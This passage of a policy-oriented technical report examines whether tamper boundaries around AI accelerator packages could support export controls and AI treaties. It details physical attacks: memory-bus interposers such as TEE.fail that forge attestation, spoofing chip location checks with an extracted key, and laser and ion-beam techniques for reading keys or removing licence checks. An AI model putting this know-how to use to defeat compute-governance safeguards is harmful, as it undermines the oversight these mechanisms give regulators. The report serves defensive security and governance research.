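# Tamper protection at the package level for AI accelerators with on-package memory

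## What is inside an AI accelerator package, and why draw a tamper boundary around it?

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs the large matrix multiplications neural networks rely on. Many of those in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Each one comes as a package, a unit of silicon dies and memory that a manufacturer solders to a circuit board. Whoever owns the board can heat the package, cut it open or put probes on it.

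Tamper protection makes physical interference with a device difficult, leaves evidence of it, or makes the device react to it. Makers of cryptographic coprocessors, the modules that hold secret keys for banks and others, have built it for decades. The security features of AI accelerators were designed to keep the tenants of a shared cloud apart, not to protect against the hardware's owner. Export controls and proposed AI treaties may make the owner a potential attacker, because they may require a chip to work against its owner's wishes. A tamper boundary is the closed surface within which a designer aims to prevent or detect physical interference. The question here is whether such a boundary can be built around the package alone.

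### From the cooler down to the solder balls

Nvidia's B200, a current AI accelerator, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study that the British research agency ARIA commissioned. The cooler, the topmost layer, removes this heat. It is either a finned block in a stream of air or a metal plate with liquid running through it. Some packages have a lid, a metal cover over the dies, under the cooler. Lidless packages leave the silicon exposed to the cooler, since every extra layer makes the heat harder to remove.

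The B200 has two compute dies, each close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 26 by 33 millimetres. They are mounted face down, an arrangement called flip-chip, so the transistors face the circuit board and the bare silicon back faces up. Lifting the cooler off a lidless package therefore exposes the back of the circuit. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the compute dies, each made of memory dies with connections running vertically through them.

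All of these sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer whose very fine wiring joins them. Engineers call this arrangement 2.5D integration, and its purpose is speed. For the older H100, Petrie and Aarne give bandwidths of about 3 terabytes a second between the compute die and its HBM, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink (Nvidia's connection between GPUs), and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe (the general connection to the rest of the server). The heaviest traffic therefore stays inside the package, which is a large part of why the package is an appealing place for a tamper boundary.

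Tiny solder bumps join the dies to the interposer, and a resin called underfill fills the gaps between the bumps. The resin holds the parts together when they heat up and expand by different amounts. The interposer sits on the substrate, a laminated board with coarser wiring. Solder balls on the underside of the substrate attach the package to the circuit board and carry power, clock signals and all data entering or leaving the package.

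### What an attacker would want

Three things inside the package are worth an attack, and they call for different kinds of success.

One of the secrets inside the package is the attestation key, the private key a device uses to sign statements about its identity and the software it runs. In normal use, this key never leaves the device. On the H100, attestation ultimately depends on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the GPU, according to a RAND study cited in Ansari (2026), *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. On the H100's generation and on Blackwell, the B200's generation, a dedicated security processor starts from permanent memory and checks the next layer of firmware before it runs, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. An attacker who copies the attestation key can sign in the device's name from any computer, while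 the device keeps working as before.

Another is the logic that enforces a rule, such as a licence check or a counter of operations performed. Here the attacker has nothing to read and only needs to change or skip a step. If the key survives the change, the device signs false statements with a genuine key, which is arguably worse for a regulator than a device that stops responding.

The package also holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, in HBM while the model runs. These matter when the hardware and the model have different owners. A thief needs to steal the weights only once, while the other two assets are usually worth attacking only in quantity.

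### Smuggler, company, state

Smuggling is the best documented of the threats, and so far it has relied on paperwork. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, maps routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that a shell company in a third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. If chips had to pass a check to be sold, smugglers would need a way around it that works on every chip and costs less than the profit on each.

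Ansari sorts attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states, with no separate category for smugglers. In his account, commercial actors mostly look for logical flaws such as weakly protected firmware. Non-state groups can also use commercially available equipment to disturb a chip's supply voltage or infer its secrets from its power draw. A well-funded company with its own data centre in a tolerant jurisdiction could plausibly do all of this. Nation-states have failure-analysis laboratories with instruments such as the focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire individual circuits.

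| Attacker | Time with the device | Tools | Devices that must give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | Days or weeks in transit | Relabelling; ready-made kits, if any exist | Every chip sold, up to thousands |
| Well-funded company | Years, as owner | Firmware analysis; voltage and power-measurement equipment | Most chips in a cluster |
| State | Years, perhaps from before the sale | Ion beams, microprobes, access to factories | One for a model or a shared secret; thousands for a cluster |

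The times in the table are rough judgements, and the last column matters most to the argument. Ansari holds that laboratory attacks do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. He worries more about a backdoor that enters at the design, packaging or foundry stage and spreads through a whole production run. That seems right for an attacker who wants to free a large cluster from some rule, but it fails for model weights and for any secret that many devices share. Petrie and Aarne give an example of a shared secret. If a chip could run only with firmware that its own key decrypts, a capable adversary would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock every chip it owns, and one disloyal employee of the manufacturer might be enough.

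### Resistance, evidence, detection, response

Engineers use four terms for what a boundary can do, and proposals often blur them under the word "tamper-proof".

Tamper resistance is how hard a device is to break into. The logic on the accelerator die is quite resistant, since Petrie and Aarne expect that altering it would take something like a focused ion beam. Tamper evidence is a lasting sign that someone got in, and the standard example is the seals that nuclear inspectors put on containers. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, though doing that unnoticed to most of the accelerators in a data centre would be much harder. Tamper detection means sensing a breach as it happens. For example, a circuit might monitor the capacitance of a long, folded conductor in the enclosure wall, which changes when a drill cuts the conductor. Tamper response is what the device then does by itself,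 such as erasing its keys (zeroization). An enclosure can also combine evidence and response if its key is derived from the physical properties of the wall, so that a breach destroys the key.

Which of these a designer needs depends on whether the attacker minds being caught. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for a treaty, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors do not try to make cheating impossible. Petrie and Aarne agree when the goal is to verify what chips have done, but they say a promise about future use requires a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator, because a broken seal would not deter a state willing to break its promise openly.

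Tamper evidence is less useful against smugglers than either source acknowledges. Nobody inspects a GPU in an undeclared data centre, so a visible mark on its lid deters no one. Tampering would only be exposed if it had an effect detectable from outside, such as the loss of the signing key, which makes the chip fail its next remote check.

### Why governance proposals lean on the enclosure

Much of the writing on international AI agreements assumes that hardware can monitor or restrict its own use. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed in *How to Catch a GPU*, four call for on-chip verification mechanisms and four call for kill switches. They also point out that inspectors can cut the power to a whole facility as a last resort, so on-chip mechanisms are not the only way to enforce a treaty. However, these mechanisms could let permitted work continue without an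 inspector watching it.

The most developed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, described by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It puts each AI chip and its memory into one secure enclosure with a smaller chip called a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and everything outside, with access to the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It encrypts and signs what leaves, so it can sign a claim such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computation to train", and another guarantee processor or a foreign government can check the signature without seeing the model.

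Enforcement is optional in the design. The owner, a regulator or a group of states could hold the power to set rules, for example that no large training run proceeds without a valid licence. Rules could also expire, so that the guarantee processor blocks the chip if a required firmware update, perhaps every three months, does not arrive. A separate circuit monitors the enclosure. If the enclosure is breached, the circuit wipes the secrets on both chips, including the signing key, and may also blow a large number of microscopic fuses so that the accelerator never runs again. The circuit has no connection that would let anyone trigger it remotely, which matters to a buyer who fears that someone abroad could disable its chips.

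The whole scheme depends on the enclosure. If someone can bypass the guarantee processor with a few wires, or has copied its key, the processor is worse than no assurance, because other parties will have relaxed because they trusted it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but concede that early ones may have to compromise on security. Ansari classes flexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, and they cannot estimate the cost per device.

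### Location checks depend on a key in the chip

FlexHEG is a proposal, but location reporting, a simpler mechanism with the same weakness, is already in use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that a chip that reports its location accurately lets an honest owner show that nobody has diverted it and lets governments target export controls more narrowly.

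The usual technique is to time the GPU's replies. A server at a known place sends a challenge, and the GPU signs a reply with its attestation key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time *t*, the signer is within a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A GPU in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, while a GPU in the same city could easily answer sooner. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only scheme would cost under $1,000,000 to set up and maintain for several years.

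The timing is hard to cheat because an attacker can add delay but not remove it. However, the measurement locates the key, which shows where the GPU is only if the two are still together. If a smuggler puts a copy of the key in a small computer in Kuala Lumpur, the GPU could be anywhere. If every GPU has its own key, the smuggler has to extract one for each unit sold, so the protection adds about the cost of one extraction to each smuggled GPU.

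Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has the same foundation. According to Nvidia, a program on the server collects measurements from the GPU, which the GPU signs with certificates that trace back to Nvidia. A remote service compares them with reference values from the firmware build and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. The comparison would reveal altered firmware, but not that someone had opened the package. The service only monitors the H100's generation and does not provide attestation for it. The RAND study that Ansari draws on states that existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

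Nvidia's location-tracking tool was opt-in when the company described it in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas AI cloud providers to use the tool for US government audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that the research group Epoch AI counted worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite that count.

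Legislation may widen this. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against the diversion of exported chips, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In early December, the last congressional leader whose consent it needed agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The defence bill still had to pass, so the measure was not yet law.

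The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require location checks by signal. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists on-site audits and legal attestations as alternatives to location trackers, and an audit needs no secret stored in the chip. Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the first requirements would be due within a year of enactment and must use techniques that are feasible at that date. Stronger mechanisms would wait for an assessment and could take about four years in total. A tamper boundary at the package could only come in that later round. However, the same text requires companies to report evidence of tampering, which assumes that tampering leaves evidence.

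The act would show where chips are without switching any off. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, plans a stricter bill that would require an advanced processor to verify a licence before it connects. That would give attackers a reason to target the licence-checking logic as well as the key.

### Package, board, tray or rack

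A designer can draw the boundary around a single package, a circuit board with one accelerator, a tray of several, or a whole rack. Petrie and Aarne think the larger enclosures are quicker to build, because they need less integration with a particular accelerator and less help from its maker. Larger enclosures can also keep tools away from the chips.

A seal applied when the package is assembled is already in place when the chip leaves the factory. This matters because smugglers typically take chips in transit. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that delay-based checks reveal little during shipping and storage, before the chips are switched on. An enclosure around a data centre's racks is fitted only after that period. Very few sites would need to apply the seal, because TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, dominates the advanced packaging of frontier accelerators.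 Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale.

The other argument for drawing the boundary at the package is its small size. A smaller surface has less room for flaws, and a breach exposes one accelerator, whereas a breached rack may expose dozens. Repairs also favour the package, because a secure enclosure should preferably never be opened once sealed. If each accelerator has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 has a 1 − 0.99⁷², or about 52 per cent, chance of at least one failure. The rack's owner must then break the seal, go without the failed accelerator or have installed spares from the start. With package-level protection, the owner can replace just the failed package.

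However, the boundary must let 1,200 watts of heat out through a very small area, data that crosses it to other accelerators needs encryption, and building it requires the manufacturer's cooperation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a flexHEG built into the hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected accelerators in frontier work, counting from when the manufacturer starts. Even if work had started in April 2025, when they published, that would have happened around 2029 at the earliest, two years after the deployment date in their design goals.

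## How hard is it to reach the memory and wiring inside the package?

The wires that carry the most data in an AI accelerator connect the compute die to its HBM and stay inside the package. A server processor's memory modules sit in sockets on the motherboard, so anyone who opens the case can insert a device between a module and its socket. In 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that did this. These attacks are a good measure of what an accelerator gains by having its memory inside the package.

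### Taps on a server's memory

Cloud providers rent out servers with trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor that are meant to hide a customer's data even from whoever runs the machine. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts what it writes to the memory modules because they lie outside it. It also signs attestations, so a remote customer can check that a program is running in a TEE.

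Each attack used a memory interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. This is a different component from the silicon interposer in an accelerator package. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built theirs, Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The board behaves normally while the server starts, then silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to The Hacker News (2025). SecurityWeek reports that this let the researchers read protected memory in plaintext on Intel's SGX and break attestation on fully patched AMD systems. The board works only with DDR4 memory, though the researchers think a more advanced one might handle the newer DDR5.

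WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, also targets DDR4 but only records encrypted traffic. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of the interposers in these two attacks at $50 to $1,000. Researchers from the same two universities then built TEE.fail, which records traffic on DDR5. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues put its cost below $1,000, using tweezers, a simple soldering iron and outdated second-hand logic analysers, which record digital signals. Earlier estimates were around $170,000, a figure they take from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* by Lee, Jung and colleagues. That older attack learned which addresses a protected program used, whereas TEE.fail recovered keys.

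Listening to encrypted traffic can reveal secrets because the encryption is deterministic. The processor computes each ciphertext from the key, the address and the data, and from nothing else:

C = E(key, address, data)

The same data at the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper who works out which ciphertext stands for which value can recognise that value whenever it crosses the wires again. Chuang and colleagues used this to attack the Intel program that certifies a processor's attestation keys. While signing, the program uses successive pieces of a secret number to look up entries in a table. The researchers matched each lookup to a dictionary of encrypted entries and recovered the signing key from a single signing operation. They could then sign any report they liked, and Intel's checks accepted the machine as fully up to date. On AMD's newest server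 processors, the same approach recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

TEE.fail takes three minutes according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) and about fifteen according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, which would hinder a technician with a few minutes alone in a server room but not the server's owner.

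Neither chip maker promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Intel also told the researchers that no microcode update can change the encryption engine. An earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted this class of attack because its encryption varied with every write. Intel gave that up to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic. Some operators now check that a processor is in a known, guarded data centre. This helps protect customers against strangers but does little for a regulator who distrusts the data centre's owner.

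### A genuine GPU report from the wrong computer

TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of Nvidia GPUs, without anyone touching a GPU package. Nvidia's confidential computing, a protected mode for its GPUs, joins the GPU to a TEE on the server's processor, and a remote customer checks evidence from both. By forging the processor's evidence, Chuang and colleagues could pass off a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications accepted it while the workloads ran without any TEE protection.

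The GPU's signing key stayed secret, so a sealed package would not have prevented this. The weakness was in the link between the GPU's statement and the machine that presented it. A regulator who wants to know how a particular training run used a chip needs a signature that covers the run itself and is made inside the accelerator's boundary. FlexHEG's guarantee processor handles the accelerator's data directly, so it would be better placed to produce one than a host processor whose memory sits in sockets.

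### From a socket to solder bumps

An HBM stack carries the same kind of signals as a memory module, but over far more wires and a much shorter distance.

| | DDR5 module in a server | HBM3 or HBM3E stack |
|---|---|---|
| Data lines | 64, plus some for error correction | 1,024 |
| Spacing of contacts | 0.85 mm | About 0.05 mm |
| Route to the processor | Several centimetres across the motherboard | A few millimetres through the interposer |
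| Joint | Socket, made to open | Solder bumps sealed in underfill |

A B200 has eight memory stacks with 1,024 data lines each, for a total of 8,192. The next generation, HBM4, doubles the number per stack to 2,048. The bottom die of each stack connects through very fine solder bumps, called micro-bumps, to a silicon interposer or to a smaller silicon bridge that does the same job (Electronic Design, *HBM4 and SPHBM4*).

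The number of wires is a weaker barrier than it looks, because an attacker doesn't need to read every line. Intel's TEEs require at least 16 memory channels, but TEE.fail monitored only one, after steering the data of interest onto it. An HBM3 channel is only 64 lines wide. Speed is no great obstacle either, since at 3 terabytes a second each of the H100's 5,120 data lines carries about 4.7 gigabits a second, roughly the rate of a DDR5 line.

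The way the parts are joined is the larger obstacle. There is no socket where an attacker could insert a board, and the wires run under the dies, inside the interposer. An attacker would have to lift off a memory stack or the compute die without cracking it, make a new layer with matching contacts, and reconnect thousands of bumps so that the signals still arrive on time. This takes something close to an advanced packaging line, so smugglers could not do it, and most companies probably could not either. Nobody appears to have published a working tap on HBM traffic, but that is only modest evidence of the difficulty, since few university groups can afford to destroy a series of H100s.

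What an attacker gains by tapping the memory depends on the target. One tapped channel out of the B200's 128 would expose less than 1 per cent of a model's weights if the accelerator spreads them evenly. An attacker looking for the attestation key would probably find nothing there, because the fused key is never visible to software, firmware or the host, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Intel's signing program, by contrast, used tables in ordinary external memory, which made the TEE.fail attack possible.

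### Does anyone encrypt HBM traffic?

In its post introducing confidential computing on the H100, Nvidia calls on-package HBM "secure against everyday physical attack tools" and says the GPU does not encrypt it. The compute engines work on plaintext data in GPU memory, and memory bandwidth is the same with confidential computing on or off. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, a company white paper (Nertney, 2023), sets the goal that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory should leak nothing, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

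Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the B200's generation, encrypts HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100, a close relative of the B200, introduces HBM encryption, though its experiments did not include that chip. *CloakLM* (2026) states that on both generations the weights sit in HBM as plaintext, protected by access controls that limit which software can read them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, also says that HBM is unencrypted.

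Nvidia's release notes favour the second account. For the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit outside the GPU package, Nvidia (2025) states that the GPU encrypts its traffic to memory. The B200 entry in the same document has no such statement. Most likely, Nvidia encrypts memory traffic that leaves the package but not HBM traffic, which it trusts because it stays inside. This is an inference from an omission, so a clear statement from Nvidia could overturn it.

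Nvidia's marketing does not show whether its newer chips encrypt HBM. *Confidential AI Solutions* says that confidential computing "encrypts and protects data during execution" on Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. The same claim covers Blackwell and the H100's generation, so it cannot mean that the GPU encrypts HBM.

HBM is left in plaintext for speed. *CloakLM* argues that encrypting every memory access would slow the GPU prohibitively. Nvidia's early H100 software could encrypt only about 4 gigabytes a second between the server's processor and the GPU, while the GPU's HBM moves 3 terabytes a second. But the server's processor caused that limit, and dedicated circuits are much faster. The RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to memory that moves more than 1.5 terabytes a second. *CloakLM* therefore seems to overstate the slowdown, though nobody has shown how large it would be for an accelerator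 with several times that bandwidth.

Encryption of HBM would also have to hide when data repeats. On the PCIe link, the H100 combines its key with a number that changes for each message, so identical messages produce different ciphertexts and a replayed message fails the check. If HBM used the deterministic encryption of server processors, an attacker with a tap inside the package could exploit repeated ciphertexts, as TEE.fail did. Using a new number for every write would require storage and extra memory traffic, which Intel avoided when it moved SGX to larger memories.

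An attacker may also find wires just outside the package easier to tap. According to Nvidia's release notes, the H100's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted, so an eavesdropper who wants data in transit has little reason to start with HBM. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic.

### Dies joined without solder

Newer packages stack compute dies as well as memory, and some join the dies by hybrid bonding. The manufacturer takes two surfaces, each with small copper pads set in a glass-like insulator, and polishes them until they are almost perfectly flat. The insulators stick together on contact, and heat then expands the copper until the facing pads fuse. The pads can be about 9 micrometres apart or closer, which gives more than 12,000 connections per square millimetre, compared with about 400 for bumps 50 micrometres apart.

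Hybrid bonding joins the copper and insulator of two dies directly, leaving no gap for a probe or an extra layer. Repair shops separate soldered parts by melting the solder bumps at a little over 200 °C, but copper melts at 1,085 °C, far above what the circuits survive. Prying tends to tear through the wiring on either side of the bond, because the insulators hold nearly as firmly as the material around them. An attacker who tried to reach a live signal between two such dies would destroy the connection carrying it.

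Few accelerators have this protection where it would matter most. AMD's MI300 series bonds its compute dies onto the dies beneath them, but the two compute dies in Nvidia's B200 lie side by side. HBM stacks connect to the interposer through micro-bumps.

A fully bonded stack can still be reached from outside. In a face-down stack, the back of the top die faces the cooler, and light can reach the die's transistors through the silicon. Through-silicon vias, the vertical copper connections that pass through a thinned die, carry power and signals from the bottom of the stack to the top, so interference at the bottom can travel upwards without anyone separating the dies.

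Test ports are another way to reach the memory. A manufacturer can't probe the inner dies once they are stacked, so it builds a test route into the bottom die. HBM stacks have such a route. If an accelerator maker connects it to the package's solder balls and fails to lock it, an attacker may be able to read memory without cutting anything, however strong the bonds are.

### What a failure-analysis laboratory can open

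Commercial laboratories take these packages apart. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* reports structural and materials analyses of a Micron HBM3E stack from an Nvidia HGX B300 server. X-ray equipment can show bumps and vias in an intact package, and a laboratory can grind or etch a stack down layer by layer. Stacking therefore does not hide how a device is built, and hybrid bonding mainly slows the work.

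A cross-section of an unpowered memory stack reveals nothing about the model that ran on it, because DRAM loses its contents within seconds of losing power at normal temperatures. The contents last longer in the cold, so in a cold-boot attack, a thief chills a memory module and moves it to another machine. HBM is soldered in place, so a thief can't move it quickly. According to Nertney, the H100 also blocks access to its memory after a reset until the firmware has erased it.

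Fused keys, by contrast, remain when the power is off, so a laboratory can sacrifice a device, remove the layers above the fuses and try to read them without time pressure. Stacking adds work at the start but gives no lasting protection. Each successful attempt destroys a GPU and reveals that GPU's key, or the key for a whole product line if the devices share one.

Stacking is thus a good barrier against an attacker who needs the device to keep working, such as a company that wants to tap memory traffic on chips it still uses. For an attacker with a laboratory and a few spare samples, it mostly makes the attack more expensive. Someone who can alter a package before assembly avoids the barrier, since an extra die would already be inside when the manufacturer seals the stack.

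### A guarantee chiplet under the memory

Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes a way for regulators to benefit from how hard these wires are to reach. An open-source "guarantee chiplet" would sit beneath the HBM stacks, where it could read the data passing between the accelerator and its memory. FlexHEG, which Petrie also helped design, instead monitors the accelerator's external connections.

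The chiplet could attest to snapshots of memory or to the instructions that the GPU fetched. It could also verify a random sample of the computations and data transfers in a claimed workload. If an owner falsified 10,000 steps of a run and the chiplet checked each step with a probability of one in a thousand, the chance of missing them all would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005 per cent. A small chiplet could therefore catch large-scale cheating without repeating the whole computation, as long as the owner cannot predict which steps it will check.

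Petrie claims that a chiplet in this position has direct access to the system's memory, could work with several makers' accelerators because HBM follows a common standard, and gets "inherent physical tamper-resistance" from its place in the package. Its guarantees would not depend on the accelerator die being trustworthy, which is attractive to a government that does not trust the accelerator's designer.

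The claim that the chiplet's position makes it hard to bypass is plausible. The chiplet would sit between the memory dies and the interposer, so an attacker who wanted to escape the monitor without losing the accelerator's memory would have to reroute more than a thousand data lines per stack. That is about as hard as tapping HBM, and the attacker would have to repeat it on every stack of every accelerator.

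The claim is weaker for the chiplet's key. An attacker willing to sacrifice the device can remove the memory from above and then attack the chiplet like any other die that holds a secret. The package's geometry does not show whether someone has copied the key, so the design would still need sensors or a key that is destroyed when the package is damaged. An intact chiplet would also miss computations that fit entirely in the accelerator's on-die memory, but this matters little for training large models, whose weights far exceed the tens of megabytes available there.

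The proposal also conflicts with encrypting HBM. If the accelerator encrypted its memory traffic, the chiplet would see only ciphertext and could check very little. The chiplet could hold the keys or do the encrypting itself, but then the wires between it and the accelerator would also need protection, and anyone who broke into the chiplet would get the model weights as well as the signing key. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, discusses compute under memory as part of HBM's roadmap, but a monitor there would still need a memory maker willing to build it into the stack and an accelerator maker willing to buy that stack.

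## Can an attacker read or change a compute die through its back?

The wires that are so hard to tap lie underneath the compute die, but only the cooler and sometimes a lid cover its back. Silicon absorbs visible light but lets infrared through at wavelengths beyond about one micrometre, so an infrared laser aimed at the back of the die can reach the transistors on the far side.

Chip engineers look for faults in new chips through the back of the die because many layers of metal wiring hide the transistors from the front. They mainly use a laser scanning microscope, which moves a focused beam across the die point by point and records the response. Failure-analysis laboratories around the world have these microscopes. Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues report in *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) that renting one costs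 about $300 an hour, including an operator.

### Taking off the cooler

Flip-chip mounting spares an attacker much of the preparation. Krachenfels and colleagues had to open the packages of two of their three chips and solder those chips upside down onto custom boards. The third, an FPGA (a chip whose logic the customer configures), came in a flip-chip package with a bare back and needed no preparation. A lidless accelerator is just as accessible once its cooler is off. Removing a metal lid adds a step, but not a difficult one.

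A chip's circuits do not easily detect the removal of its heat sink or of silicon from its back. Mosavirik and Tajik note in *BackMon* that a heat sink usually has no electrical connection to the chip, and that the back of the silicon carries no signal that a circuit could monitor for grinding or polishing.

Protections on the die also tend to leave its back exposed. *Si Substrate Backside* (Nagata and Miki, 2024) describes a typical security chip whose secure zone is walled off from the circuits beside it, while voltages, radio waves and light pass through the silicon to the back. A needle touching the bare back picks up small voltage changes caused by the circuits below. With about 10,000 recordings of these changes from an unprotected encryption circuit, an attacker can work out its 128-bit key without a microscope.

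Accelerator packages also have resin around their dies. In *Physical Security Assessment of Advanced Packaging Structures*, Biswas, Varshney and colleagues removed it from an Nvidia Tesla P100, an older accelerator that already had its GPU die and HBM on a silicon interposer. They used a narrow jet of oxygen plasma, which cleared the resin even from the slit between the GPU and the memory. They report no damage and say the method leaves a die working. The plasma uncovered the compute die, but the gap under the dies was too narrow for it to reach the micro-bumps, so the memory wiring stayed covered.

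### Six ways through the silicon

| Technique | What the attacker does | What it yields | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon emission analysis | Records the faint infrared glow of switching transistors | Where and when circuits are active, and sometimes a key | Many repetitions of one operation |
| Optical probing | Measures how a transistor changes reflected laser light | The signal at one point, or a map of all circuits switching at a chosen frequency | Many repetitions of one operation |
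| Thermal laser stimulation | Heats memory cells with a laser and records the supply current | The contents of the memory | Data that stay still, and a quiet power supply |
| Laser logic state imaging | Makes the supply voltage oscillate while scanning with a laser | A snapshot of every bit in the scanned area | Data that stay still, and control of the supply |
| Laser fault injection | Fires a light pulse at a transistor | A wrong bit, which may skip a check | Precise aim and timing |
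| Circuit editing | Cuts or joins wires with a focused ion beam | A lasting change to the logic | Removal of silicon, and one edit per circuit |

Photon emission and optical probing work only on circuits that keep switching, and each event gives a very weak signal, so the attacker must combine signals from many runs. Designers can disrupt this by mixing fresh random numbers into every run. This defense doesn't affect the two imaging techniques that read data at rest, because they need only one scan.

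Laser logic state imaging and thermal laser stimulation both rely on how a chip stores a bit. A static memory cell holds it in two small circuits, each with one transistor that conducts and one that does not. Which two conduct depends on whether the bit is 0 or 1. In laser logic state imaging, the attacker makes the supply voltage rise and fall at a known frequency. The electric field in the conducting transistors varies at the same frequency, as does the light they reflect, while the other transistors stay dark in the image. In thermal laser stimulation, the attacker uses a laser to warm a spot on a conducting transistor. The heat creates a small voltage, which makes a transistor that should be off conduct slightly, so the chip draws more current. The attacker plots the current against the position of the laser and reads the bit from the pattern of bright spots.

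A laser's wavelength determines whether an attacker can use it only to observe a circuit or also to disturb it. Light at 1,064 nanometres has just enough energy to free electrons in silicon, and a strong pulse creates a current that can flip a bit. Light at 1,300 nanometres has too little energy to free electrons, so an attacker can scan with it for hours without upsetting the circuit, and ordinary silicon light sensors do not respond to it.

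A laser fault in a fixed-logic chip such as a GPU is temporary, while an ion beam makes a permanent change. An attacker who wants to remove a licence check for good would therefore prefer the ion beam. An attacker who wants to read a key may need both: the ion beam to cut the chip's internal clock so that the data stays still, and the laser to scan it.

### Keys from real chips

In 2021, Krachenfels and colleagues published an attack that can read a stored key without knowledge of the chip's layout. They used a Hamamatsu PHEMOS-1000, a commercial failure-analysis microscope, on a Xilinx Kintex UltraScale, a 20-nanometre FPGA that keeps a 256-bit key in a small battery-powered memory. They loaded known random keys, took a thermal image for each, and trained neural networks to predict the key bits from the images. Each image took about two minutes, and 100 were enough to locate all 256 bits.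 At the rental price, that much microscope time costs about $1,000. In most runs, the networks predicted the bits they had learned without error on images they had not seen.

The same approach worked on a Texas Instruments microcontroller (180 nanometres) and on the registers of an Intel Cyclone IV FPGA (60 nanometres), this time with laser logic state imaging. It was slower on the microcontroller, where the researchers filled the rest of the memory with random data and needed 800 images (about $52,000 of rented time) to find the 512 key bits reliably. The trained model should work on every device of that type, but the team inferred this from the results on one device and did not attack a second.

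The method only works if the attacker can write different keys into a practice device, and the researchers concede that it cannot read keys stored in one-time-programmable fuses. GPU manufacturers store each chip's root keys in such fuses. But a chip has to copy a key out of its fuses before using it, and the copy sits in ordinary memory cells or registers. An attacker who takes apart one sample and finds where the copy is stored could image that spot on any other device with the same layout.

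The earlier study by Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, shows what such an image would yield. They targeted encryption circuits protected by masking, the standard defence against attackers who measure power consumption. Masking splits each secret bit into several random shares, which reveal the bit only when combined:

x = x₀ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ … ⊕ x_d

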